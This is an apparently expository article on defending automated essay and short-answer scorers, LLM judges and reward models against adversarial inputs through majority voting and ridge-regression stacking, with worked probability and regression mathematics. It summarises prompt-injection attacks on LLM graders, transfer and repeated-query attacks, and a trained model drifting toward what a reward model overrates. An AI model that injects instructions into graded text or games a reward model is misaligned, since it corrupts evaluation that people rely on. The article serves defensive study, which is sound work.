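# Majority voting and ridge-regression stacking as defences against adversarial inputs in text scoring

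## How text scorers are fooled, and two ways to combine them

Automated text scoring, the use of software to mark written work, began in the 1960s with programs that graded school essays. Examination boards now run such programs on short answers and essays, teachers use large language models (LLMs) to grade coursework, and AI developers use one model to grade the output of another. In each case somebody gains from a high score, and some texts get one without deserving it. One defence is to use an ensemble, a group of models that all score every text, and combine their outputs into a single score. Majority vote and stacking are two simple ways to combine them, and how much protection they give depends first of all on what errors the individual models make.

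### Kinds of scorer

Here, a scorer is any model that reads a text and returns a mark, a label such as "correct", or a probability that the answer is correct. The oldest kind is trained on answers that people have already marked, and is either a classifier, which outputs a label, or a regressor, which outputs a number. Early versions used features that their designers picked by hand, such as word length or the number of spelling errors. Newer ones use a neural network that learns its own features from the text. Hand-picked features are still useful. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Estonian trial exams in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, and found that regressors built on counts of corrections beat LLMs at marking punctuation and spelling.

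In similarity matching, the scorer searches a store of marked answers for the one closest in meaning to the new answer and copies its mark. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked a medical exam system of this type in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the answer and usually a marking rubric in its prompt, and writes a mark. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained on pairs of texts, using records of which text in each pair people preferred. It returns one number per text, which developers use to train another model.

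Real systems often mix these approaches. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes how test providers handle the opacity of LLMs. Some leave the final score to human raters, and others stick to features that people define. The Duolingo English Test lets an LLM rate individual features, but each rating can affect only one component of the score.

The best of these scorers grade ordinary answers well. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Their best LLM grader differed from the human mark by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, replaced one human rater with the best combination of LLM and prompt, and agreement among the raters held steady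 or rose on 91 of 103 marking criteria. But Habibullah and colleagues also found that a short instruction to grade strictly pushed 14 of 17 open-weights models to average errors of 8 points or more, so even without an attack, the marks depended on the instruction as well as the answer.

### Adversarial input

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) defines adversarial input as any change to an essay designed to fool a scoring system into giving an inflated score. We widen the definition to include texts written from scratch, so an adversarial input here is a text written or altered to obtain a higher score than it deserves.

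An honest wrong answer differs from an adversarial input, even though a scorer may wrongly accept either. A student who misremembers a diagnosis writes what she believes, and developers train and test scorers on marked answers that contain many errors like hers. An adversarial input is designed to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, and the training data may contain nothing like it. High accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a scorer resists cheating.

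In image recognition, adversarial changes are typically too small for a person to notice, but in essays they are usually obvious. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, asked 200 people to score essays before and after such changes. The raters always scored the altered version lower, by about 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale. The five automatic scorers in the same study took off at most 2 points, and for some kinds of insertion they added one point.

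The main kinds of attack are padding and repetition, meaningless strings of relevant words, lists of answers that may include the right one, and prompt injection, in which the answer contains instructions or fake marking examples meant for an LLM judge. Gaming strategies are attacks that an examinee could produce without technical tools. Trigger words found by computer search are also adversarial inputs, but they are hardly gaming strategies.

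Two rates measure the damage. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of answers deserving no credit that the scorer marks correct:

FPR = undeserving answers marked correct ÷ all undeserving answers

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that change the score or verdict by a set amount:

ASR = attacks that produce the set change ÷ all attacks tried

FPR depends only on the final mark, while ASR compares that mark with what the same answer would have received without the attack, or with what a plain attempt at the same question would have received. ASR also depends heavily on the "set amount". In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had language models answer science questions either plainly or with several hedged answers at once, and gave LLM judges the reference answer to compare against. For one pairing of answering model and judge, on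 the quantitative questions, hedging had an ASR of 1.1% when the judge could say only yes or no and success meant turning a wrong verdict into a right one. When marks ranged from 0 to 1 and any increase counted as success, the ASR was 48.9%. The average mark barely changed, because many of those successes were small increases cancelled out by decreases elsewhere, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success.

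### What fools a single scorer

The standard early demonstration is by Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*. They trained two scorers on real student answers to ten short-answer questions from a public dataset, then tested them on 25,000 worthless answers they had generated: random characters, random words, lists of nouns from the topic, correct answers with the words shuffled, and text from an early language model. The first scorer, a conventional classifier working from short sequences of letters and words, gave at least partial credit to about 23% of the worthless answers. The second, a neural network, agreed better with human markers on real answers but gave at least partial credit to about 47% of the worthless ones. Up to 60% of shuffled answers got credit. Each scorer had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of random character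 strings.

The conventional scorer gave credit to random strings that happened to contain certain pairs of letters. During training, it had learned to credit these pairs because they often appear in good answers, either within words or as units such as "kg" in a chemistry answer.

Ding and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means adding adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the scorer's training data. Training on shuffled answers worked best. The conventional scorer then rejected most, though not all, of the worthless answers and lost little accuracy on real ones. Another of their remedies was to make the scorer ignore letter sequences. Such a scorer is much harder to fool with nonsense, but it also stops recognising misspelt words, so it penalises weak spellers who know the answer.

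Essay scorers of the same period had a similar weakness. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) found in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* that neural scorers treated an essay much like a bag of words. Deleting a carefully chosen quarter of the words hardly changed a scorer's agreement with human marks, while adding a few well-chosen words changed the score in about 95% of samples.

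Text-scoring models have improved enormously, but a more recent one could still be fooled by repetition. Ravindran and Choi tested a transformer network trained on some 15,500 school essays, whose scores agreed very well with those of human raters. Appending ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the average score slightly, and adding a paragraph of ornate, empty prose did not raise it either. But when they pasted in a second copy of the essay, the average score rose by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6, and with a third copy it rose by 1.28. Nearly 80% of essays gained at least one point from a single repetition. Long essays tend to be better, and the model apparently used length as a sign of quality.

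In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran the same duplication test on a scorer in which LLMs rate an answer for particular features, such as whether the student proposes a way to settle a conflict, and a regression turns the ratings into a mark from 1 to 5. Here duplication lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82. The trick may have failed because a second copy of an answer contains no new features to reward. Restating the question had no effect, and answers to a different question on an unrelated skill averaged 1.69. These results are encouraging, but they concern one system, both authors work for the company that makes it, and they did not test prompt injection. A memorised stock sentence still raised marks a little, and only 35% of the answers on an unrelated skill received the lowest possible mark.

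LLM judges are vulnerable to prompt injection. Karjus and colleagues inserted one instruction into each of 100 essays and had GPT-4.1 mark them with an unprotected prompt. Every essay's score rose, by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 and a maximum of 16. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly, using five LLM graders and 30 questions with 100 real student answers each, and counted any rise in the score as a success. The mean attack success rate was 56.9%. Even with a warning in the grader's prompt, the rate stayed above 30% for most models.

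Khatore and colleagues' judges, by contrast, mostly resisted the attacks. All but one very small model usually scored wordy and hedged answers lower than plain ones. The two findings are compatible because Khatore and colleagues supplied a reference answer and tested only padding, hedging and contradiction, whereas Li and colleagues' attacks tampered with the grading instructions.

The most important thing about these attacks for an ensemble is that they work unevenly, because the scorers that aren't fooled can outvote or outweigh those that are. Duplication raises the mark from one essay scorer and lowers it from another. In Li and colleagues' test, the hand-written injections succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but less than 10% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, their third kind of attack, a long run of invented marking examples, also worked on Claude,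 with a success rate of up to 72% on one group of questions.

### Three attacker positions

How much a test of a defence proves depends on what the attacker could do. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In text scoring the goal is nearly always a higher score, so attacks are distinguished by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The evidence on ensembles covers attackers in three positions.

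The weakest attacker makes one submission and gets no feedback. An example is an exam candidate who has heard that a trick works and tries it once, without knowing which model does the marking. Ding and colleagues' nonsense answers and Li and colleagues' hand-written injections are both attacks of this kind.

An attacker is better off if he can tune a text against a model he has access to, perhaps a public LLM, before submitting it to the real system. This is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two models share a weakness. Li and colleagues built one by having an LLM propose insertions, scoring them with Gemini 3 Flash on practice questions, and keeping whichever raised the marks most. They then tested the best one on all five graders with new questions. It did worse than the hand-written versions, and its success varied more. They attribute this to the attacking model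 receiving only a score, which shows that an attempt failed but not why.

The strongest of the three attackers can query the target system repeatedly and adjust the text after each score. A student can do this on a practice website that marks unlimited drafts. A language model trained on a reward model's scores is in a similar position, because each round of training is another set of queries. The language model may drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, even if nobody intends an attack. A defence that stops the exam candidate may not work against this kind of attacker, which can keep searching until it finds a text that gets past the whole ensemble.

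### Combining five scores

Suppose an examinee lists several diagnoses, hoping one is right, and the marking rules give no credit for such a list. Five scorers each return a probability that the answer is correct. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Scorer | Probability of "correct" | Vote | Weight in stacking | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based classifier | 0.90 | correct | 0.05 | 0.045 |
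| Neural classifier | 0.70 | correct | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Similarity matcher | 0.80 | correct | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| LLM judge 1 | 0.10 | incorrect | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| LLM judge 2 | 0.20 | incorrect | 0.35 | 0.070 |
| Ensemble | | correct, 3 to 2 | | 0.335: incorrect |

A majority vote returns the label given by more than half of the ensemble's scorers. Each probability above 0.5 counts as a vote for "correct", so three scorers vote that way and the answer wrongly gets credit. The rule needs no training data and does not use the scorers' confidence. It suits yes/no marking best, because five scorers may well produce no majority on a six-point scale.

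Stacking trains a second model, the meta-model, to predict the true score from the scorers' outputs, so it needs a set of answers that people have marked. A ridge-regression meta-model multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and sometimes adds a constant, which is zero here. Training chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. In the table, the two LLM judges have most of the total weight, presumably because they were the most reliable on the marked answers. The total is 0.335, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the answer gets no credit.

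Stacking is not always safer than majority voting. A prompt injection that fools both LLM judges but no other scorer might produce the five probabilities 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.80. Majority voting then rejects the answer by 3 to 2, while stacking with the same weights as before gives 0.665 and accepts it. Both rules accept a text that fools all five scorers.

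## The mathematics of majority voting under attack

A majority vote among five scorers accepts an undeserving answer when at least three of them accept it. How often an attack succeeds depends on how easily it fools each scorer and how much the scorers' failures overlap. In the simplest case, the scorers fail independently, meaning that one scorer's failure on a text doesn't change the chance that another will fail on it.

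### Independent failures

Take an odd number of scorers, k, so that there are no ties, and suppose an attack fools each of them with probability p. The chance that it fools one particular group of j scorers and none of the others is p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j). There are C(k, j) ways to pick j scorers out of k, and the attack needs at least m = (k + 1)/2 of them. Adding up the cases gives

P(attack fools the majority) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j = m, …, k

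With five scorers and p = 0.2, the chance of fooling exactly three is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512. The chance of fooling exactly four is 0.0064, and the chance of fooling all five is 0.0003. The total chance of fooling a majority is about 0.058, less than a third of the risk with one scorer. With p = 0.6, the three probabilities are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, and the total is about 0.68, so the ensemble is easier to fool than a single scorer.

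| Chance of fooling one scorer | 3 scorers | 5 scorers | 9 scorers | 21 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.826 |

Voting helps only when p is below one half, and adding scorers helps slowly when p is close to one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that, for p below one half, the attack's chance of fooling a majority of k scorers is at most exp(−2k(½ − p)²). This bound is loose for small ensembles (0.41 for five scorers at p = 0.2, when the true figure is 0.058), but it falls exponentially as k grows. Because the exponent squares the gap between p and one half, shrinking the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 means that the same guarantee takes nine times as many scorers. When p is above one half, the ensemble's chance of resisting the attack shrinks exponentially as k grows.

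In practice, p differs between scorers. Li and colleagues' hand-written injections fooled one model every time and another less than 10% of the time. Suppose an attack fools one scorer 95% of the time and two others 10% of the time each. It gets past a majority vote about 18% of the time, so the operator would do better to use either of the stronger scorers alone.

### Condorcet's theorem and its two conditions

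The calculation above is a version of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem with two conditions, competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. Independence means that whether one voter is right does not affect the chance that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the number of voters increases through odd values.

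A scorer can be accurate overall and still fail the competence condition on adversarial answers. Suppose 2% of answers are adversarial, and a scorer marks 97% of the honest ones correctly but only 30% of the adversarial ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, but its error rate p on adversarial answers is 0.7, and an attack gets past a majority of five such scorers 84% of the time.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Scorers who can't see one another's marks can still make the same errors if those errors have a common cause, just as jurors can all be misled by the same witness. Scorers may have learned from the same training data, they often work from the same rubric, and they all read the same submitted text. The two conditions are also hard to meet together. Votes become independent only when the common causes are held fixed, but with some of those causes fixed, voters are wrong more often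 than right. Among essays pasted in twice, for example, the scorers' remaining errors might be close to independent, but most of the scorers might also be fooled.

### The floor under a shared weakness

Now suppose that 15% of attacks fool every scorer and that the other 85% act on each scorer independently. Each scorer still fails on 20% of attacks overall, as before. The independent attacks must then account for the remaining 5 percentage points, so each of them fools a given scorer with probability 0.05/0.85, or about 0.059. At that rate they get past a majority of five only 0.19% of the time. Altogether:

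P(attack fools the majority) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0019 ≈ 0.152

The five-scorer ensemble fails on 15.2% of attacks, whereas independent scorers with the same individual failure rate would fail on 5.8%. An ensemble of three would fail on 15.8%, and one of a million on 15.0%. Requiring four votes out of five to accept an answer would still leave 15.0% and would reject more honest correct answers. An examinee who knows which attacks make up the 15% that fool every scorer will use only those and succeed every time.

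The 15% is an assumption, probably a pessimistic one for many ensembles. It implies a correlation of about 0.71 between the failures of any two scorers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average of 0.21 among ten LLM judges on ordinary comparisons. In this simple model, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a shared portion of about 5%, and an attack would then fool a majority of five about 7.9% of the time. But correlation on ordinary texts may be a poor guide to correlation under attack.

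A shared weakness can do harm even if attacks that exploit it don't fool every scorer every time. Suppose a quarter of attacks are strong and fool each scorer with probability 0.6, while the rest are weak and fool each scorer with probability 1/15. For any given attack, the scorers fail independently. A single scorer again fails on 20% of attacks. A majority vote of three scorers fails on 17.2%, five on 17.3% and 21 on 20.6%, and the rate approaches 25% as more scorers are added. With many scorers, the vote stops almost all weak attacks, which rarely worked anyway, but lets almost all strong ones through.

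In general, as the number of voters grows, the ensemble's failure rate approaches a floor. This floor equals the share of cases in which circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share in which each is equally likely to be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the available evidence limits the accuracy of even an enormous jury. Aksu likewise finds that shared causes of error create a floor exactly when they can push voters' probability of being right below one half.

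Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, replace the sharp split between kinds of input with a sliding scale of difficulty. In their model, whether a language model errs depends partly on a difficulty that all the models share and partly on noise of its own. If each model errs at rate e, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden variables that decide two models' errors, then the floor with infinitely many models is

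floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With e = 0.2, the floor is 3.0% for ρ = 0.2, 11.7% for ρ = 0.5 and 17.3% for ρ = 0.8. The result applies to the best possible way of combining the models' answers, so cleverer voting would not get below it, at least when true and false statements are equally common, as the theorem assumes. They illustrate the problem with a medical question on which a mixed group of models, with an average accuracy of 72%, voted for the right answer. A group of stronger models averaging 81% got it wrong, because nearly all of them came from one family and made the same mistake. One question proves little, but it shows how picking the most accurate scorers can produce a worse ensemble.

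### How much overlap can change

The overlap discussed so far has only made the vote less accurate, but a majority vote can benefit when the scorers fail on different inputs. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2003) derives the best and worst accuracy of a majority vote whose members are all equally accurate. It calls the arrangements that produce these two extremes the pattern of success and the pattern of failure.

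*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, an earlier paper by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, contains a small example with three classifiers and ten inputs. Here the inputs are ten attacks, numbered 1 to 10, and each scorer fails on four of them.

| Arrangement | Attacks that fool scorer A | Attacks that fool scorer B | Attacks that fool scorer C | Attacks that fool the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
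| Pattern of success | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 |
| Pattern of failure | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| In between | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1, 2 |

If three scorers each fail on 40% of attacks, their majority vote can fail on 10%, 20% or 60% of attacks, depending on how their failures overlap. If the scorers failed independently, the majority vote would fail on 35.2%.

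The limits come from counting failures. Every row has twelve, and an attack wins the vote if at least two of them fall on it. In the pattern of failure, the twelve failures form six pairs, so six attacks win. In the pattern of success, nine failures fall on nine separate attacks and the other three all fall on the tenth, so only one attack wins.

Brown and Kuncheva (2010) express this as a formula in which the ensemble's error equals the scorers' average error, minus "good" diversity, plus "bad" diversity. Good diversity is disagreement on inputs the majority gets right, and bad diversity is disagreement on inputs it gets wrong. The average error is 0.4 in both the pattern of success and the pattern of failure. In the pattern of success, one scorer in three dissents on nine of the ten attacks, and the majority is right on all nine, so the ensemble's error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the pattern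 of failure, one in three dissents on six attacks that the majority gets wrong, so the error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Making the scorers more different is therefore not enough to reduce the ensemble's error.

An attack succeeds only if at least (k + 1)/2 of the k scorers fail, so the ensemble's failure rate is at most 2k/(k + 1) times the average scorer's failure rate, p, however the failures overlap. Five scorers that each fail on 20% of attacks can together fail on at most 33%, and at best on none. Because the factor is always below 2, majority voting can never quite double the average scorer's failure rate. This guarantee is useful when p is small, but when p is 0.4 it still allows five scorers to fail together on up to 67% of attacks.

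It is hard to tell from how its members correlate where a real ensemble falls between the limits. In the last two rows of the table, every pair of scorers fails together on exactly two attacks, so any statistic computed from pairs, including the correlation, is the same. But the majority fails on six attacks in one row and two in the other. Kuncheva and colleagues listed all 28 ways of arranging the failures in their example. The vote beat a vote of independent classifiers in 12 of them, matched a single classifier in 11 and did worse than a single classifier in 5. Negative dependence helped on average, but they found no clear relationship between pairwise dependence and the accuracy of the vote. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues report that when errors concentrate in a vulnerable subgroup of a panel of LLM judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

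The 28 arrangements were not equally likely, and the paper doesn't say which ones to expect in practice. There is reason to expect the worse ones under attack, because an attacker who can test texts on several scorers will discard those that fool only scorer A and keep those that fool two at once.

### Numerical marks

A yes/no vote limits the damage any one scorer can do, since a scorer that is wildly wrong has the same vote as one that is slightly wrong. With numerical scores, the limit depends on the method of combining them. Statisticians compare methods by their breakdown point, which here is the share of scorers an attacker must corrupt to move the combined score arbitrarily far. For the mean of k scores it is 1/k, because one sufficiently extreme score can move the mean any distance. For the median of an odd number of scores it is (k + 1)/(2k), or three scorers out of five. Majority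 voting is equivalent to taking the median of votes written as 0 and 1, so it has the same breakdown point.

Real marks have a maximum, which limits how far an attack can move them, but the two methods still differ greatly. In this invented example, five scorers mark a weak essay out of 10, and an attack raises some of their marks to 10.

| Scorers fooled | Marks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
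| None | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| One | 10, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Two | 10, 10, 3, 3, 4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Three | 10, 10, 10, 3, 4 | 7.4 | 10 |

As long as the attack fools fewer than half of the scorers, the median stays within the range of the remaining honest marks. Once it fools three, the median is the worse of the two, because the mean still takes some account of the two scorers that resisted. The median also costs some accuracy on honest work: if the scorers' errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the variance of the median of five marks is about 1.4 times that of the mean. And neither method does anything about an attack that adds one point to every scorer's mark. (The geometric median extends the same idea to several marks at once, such as separate marks for content and style.)

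### Weighted votes

A plain majority vote counts the worst scorer as much as the best. If the scorers' accuracies are known, there is a better rule, which Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982 and which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse in detail. Write each vote as +1 for "correct" or −1 for "incorrect", and multiply it by

weight = log(a / (1 − a))

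where a is the scorer's accuracy. The ensemble accepts the answer if the weighted sum is positive. The weight is the logarithm of the odds that the scorer is right, hence the name log-odds weighting.

Bayes' theorem determines how much weight each scorer's vote should get. A scorer with 95% accuracy is right 19 times for every error, so its vote multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by 19. A scorer with 80% accuracy multiplies them by 4, and two independent ones that agree multiply them by 16. The first scorer should therefore prevail even when the other two both disagree with it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, giving the first scorer a weight of 2.94 and the other two 1.39 each.

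This rule minimises the chance of error if the scorers err independently, correct and incorrect answers are equally common, and the accuracies are known. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend it to language models choosing among several answers, and point out that plain majority voting is best if all the models are equally accurate. The accuracies are usually unknown, and estimating them requires marked answers. Berend and Kontorovich note that no estimated rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies.

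An attack changes those true accuracies after the operator has fixed the weights. In the example just given, the log-odds rule always follows the 95% scorer, because its weight exceeds the other two together. On honest texts, the weighted ensemble is right 95.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 94.4% for a plain majority vote. If an attack fools the best scorer 60% of the time and each of the other two still only 20% of the time, the weighted ensemble fails on 60% of the attacks and the plain majority on 23%.

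Under Aksu's "odds law", a scorer's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is good by the share of good answers the scorer accepts, divided by the share of bad answers it accepts. For the best scorer, this ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 on honest texts, but it falls to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, if every bad answer carries the attack. The ensemble's weight for that scorer is then wrong, because it still counts an acceptance as strong evidence when the acceptance now provides almost no evidence.

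Ai and colleagues estimate the models' accuracies from how their answers agree, which requires no marked answers. This beat majority voting in their tests, but the tests did not involve attacks. Scorers fooled by the same attack also agree with one another, so estimates of this kind might overstate their accuracy.

Weights learned on honest texts can help or harm a vote under attack, depending on which scorers are vulnerable. Ding and colleagues' neural scorer matched human markers better than their conventional one, but gave credit to about twice as many worthless answers. Log-odds weights based on accuracy on real students' answers would therefore have favoured the scorer that was easier to fool. Such weights would probably have helped against Li and colleagues' hand-written injections, because these always worked on one small model and usually failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6, presumably a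 better grader.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to choose the voting rule. When they applied their selection method to eight factuality datasets, it picked the plain majority vote every time. Those datasets contained natural errors, so an operator defending against cheating would also need to include adversarial answers in the trusted set.

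## The mathematics of ridge-regression stacking under attack

Log-odds weights depend only on each scorer's own accuracy, and they are the best weights only if the scorers err independently. Stacking doesn't need that assumption because it fits the weights to marked answers. The fitted weights account for overlap between scorers, so two near-duplicates don't count as separate evidence. But the weights reflect how the scorers behaved on those answers, and an attack changes that behaviour.

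### From marked answers to weights

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, introduced the procedure as a more sophisticated form of cross-validation, the practice of testing a model on data held back from its training. Suppose an operator has five scorers and 1,000 marked answers. The steps are:

1. Divide the answers into five groups, or folds, of 200.
2. Train each scorer on four folds and use it to score the fifth. Repeat this until every fold has had its turn. Each answer then has a score from a version of each scorer that did not train on it. These scores are the out-of-fold predictions.
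3. Fit the meta-model to predict the human marks from the out-of-fold predictions, which form a table with 1,000 rows and five columns.
4. Retrain each scorer on all 1,000 answers. From then on, the meta-model combines the retrained scorers' outputs on new answers.

An LLM judge that has never been trained on the marked answers does not need cross-validation folds, provided nobody used the same answers to choose its prompt.

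The folds matter because many scorers do much better on answers they trained on than on new ones. The similarity matcher is an extreme case, because it matches any answer already in its store to itself and copies the right mark. A meta-model trained on those scores would give the matcher all the weight and the other four scorers none. The ensemble would then be no better than the matcher on new answers, and an attacker would have only one scorer to fool.

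The scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested already works much like stacking, but its first-stage models rate features of an answer instead of predicting its mark.

### The ridge penalty

Write zᵢⱼ for the score that scorer j gives answer i, yᵢ for the human mark and wⱼ for the weight on scorer j. To keep the formulas short, rescale the human marks and each scorer's outputs to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ridge regression then chooses the weights that minimise

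Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first term is the squared prediction error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. Let Z be the table of scores, and y and w the lists of marks and weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives Zᵀ(y − Zw) = λw, and therefore

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Dividing through by the number of answers, n, turns this into

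w = (R + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ r

Here R holds the correlations between the scorers, and r holds each scorer's correlation with the human marks. The penalty adds λ/n to each 1 on the diagonal of R, which has the same effect as treating every scorer as noisier than it is.

### Two correlated scorers

Suppose scorers A and B correlate 0.9 with each other, A correlates 0.80 with the true score, and B correlates 0.70 with it. The least-squares weights are

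w_A = (0.80 − 0.9 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.17 / 0.19 = 0.89

w_B = (0.70 − 0.9 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.02 / 0.19 = −0.11

B is a decent scorer, but it gets a negative weight because A already supplies nearly all the useful information in B. The weights are also unstable because the small denominator magnifies any error in the correlations. If B's correlation with the true score were 0.73, the weights would be 0.75 for A and 0.05 for B.

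With 0.5 added to the diagonal, the ridge weights are

w_A = (1.5 × 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.70) / (1.5² − 0.9²) = 0.57 / 1.44 = 0.40

w_B = (1.5 × 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.80) / (1.5² − 0.9²) = 0.33 / 1.44 = 0.23

If an attack inflates A's score by 2 standard deviations and leaves B's unchanged, the ensemble's score rises by 1.79 with least squares and by 0.79 with ridge. If the attack inflates both scores by 2 standard deviations, the ensemble's score rises by 1.58 and 1.25 respectively.

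Part of this improvement disappears once the pass mark is adjusted, because the ridge weights are smaller overall and pull every score towards the average, including honest ones. The standard deviation of the ensemble's scores on honest answers falls from 0.80 under least squares to 0.61 under ridge. Suppose these scores follow a normal curve and the pass mark is 0.80, which 16% of honest answers reach under least squares. With the ridge weights, an average answer with an inflated A score reaches 0.79 and just fails, but only 9.5% of honest answers pass. If the operator lowers the pass mark to 0.61 to restore the 16% pass rate, the attack succeeds again.

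A fairer comparison divides each shift by the standard deviation of the ensemble's honest scores:

| Added to the diagonal | Weight on A | Weight on B | Correlation with true score | Shift when A is inflated | Shift when both are inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0.89 | −0.11 | 0.801 | 2.23 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.794 | 1.69 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.782 | 1.30 | 2.05 |
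| Very large | near 0 | near 0, in the ratio 7 to A's 8 | 0.773 | 1.09 | 2.05 |

By this measure, adding 0.5 cuts the effect of an attack on A by 42%, compared with 56% in the raw figures. For an attack on both scorers, the apparent 21% improvement becomes a 4% deterioration.

The weights can be split into a part that responds to what A and B have in common and a part that responds to the difference between them. Ridge keeps 79% of the least-squares weight on the common part but only 17% of the weight on the difference. This is because honest scores vary widely in the first direction and very little in the second, and ridge shrinks most where the data vary least, as Bertsimas and Ma (2024) point out in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*. Inflating A alone drives the scorers apart, so ridge suppresses much of its effect, but inflating both changes the scores in the same way a better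 answer would.

Ridge doesn't help against every attack on a single scorer. Inflating B alone lowers the least-squares score by 0.21, because B's weight there is negative, but raises the ridge score by 0.46. Some versions of stacking forbid negative weights. In this example, that would give A a weight of 0.80 and B a weight of zero, so every mark would depend on A alone.

Operators usually choose the λ that predicts best on held-back answers. If those answers are all honest, a penalty helps only because the estimated correlations are noisy, and this noise shrinks as the number of marked answers grows. With plenty of honest data, the chosen λ/n will therefore tend to be close to zero, and so will the protection it gives. An operator who wants ridge as a defence has to accept a larger penalty than the one that predicts honest answers best, or choose the penalty using attacked answers.

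### The penalty as insurance against a worst case

Adding a penalty to a regression is known as regularisation. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, work out when it amounts to preparing for an adversary. Their adversary sees the weights and then adds a table of changes, Δ, to the table of scores, Z. The operator wants the weights that leave the smallest error after the worst possible changes. If the squares of all the entries in Δ can add up to at most ρ², then

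min over w of (max over Δ of ‖y − (Z + Δ)w‖) = min over w of (‖y − Zw‖ + ρ‖w‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares.

The changes alter the prediction errors by Δw, whose length is at most ρ‖w‖, so the worst case cannot exceed the right-hand side. The adversary can reach that limit by pushing each prediction further in the direction of its existing error, by an amount proportional to that error, and dividing each push among the scorers in proportion to their weights.

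Ridge regression differs from this in squaring both terms. Weights that solve the unsquared problem also solve a ridge problem with λ = ρ‖y − Zw‖/‖w‖, provided neither length is zero. Converting ρ into λ requires the data, so an operator can't tell from λ alone how large an attack the weights allow for. In the example with A and B, adding 0.5 to the diagonal corresponds to ρ = 0.35√n, or a typical change of about 0.35 standard deviations per answer. An adversary could reach that limit by inflating A by 2 standard deviations on about 3% of the answers. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that an exact result for the squared error is possible, but it needs a more complicated limit on the adversary.

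Bertsimas and Ma get to ordinary ridge regression by a different route. They average the squared error over all the permitted changes instead of taking the worst case. Expanding the square gives

average of ‖y − (Z + Δ)w‖² = ‖y − Zw‖² − 2 × average of (y − Zw)ᵀΔw + average of ‖Δw‖²

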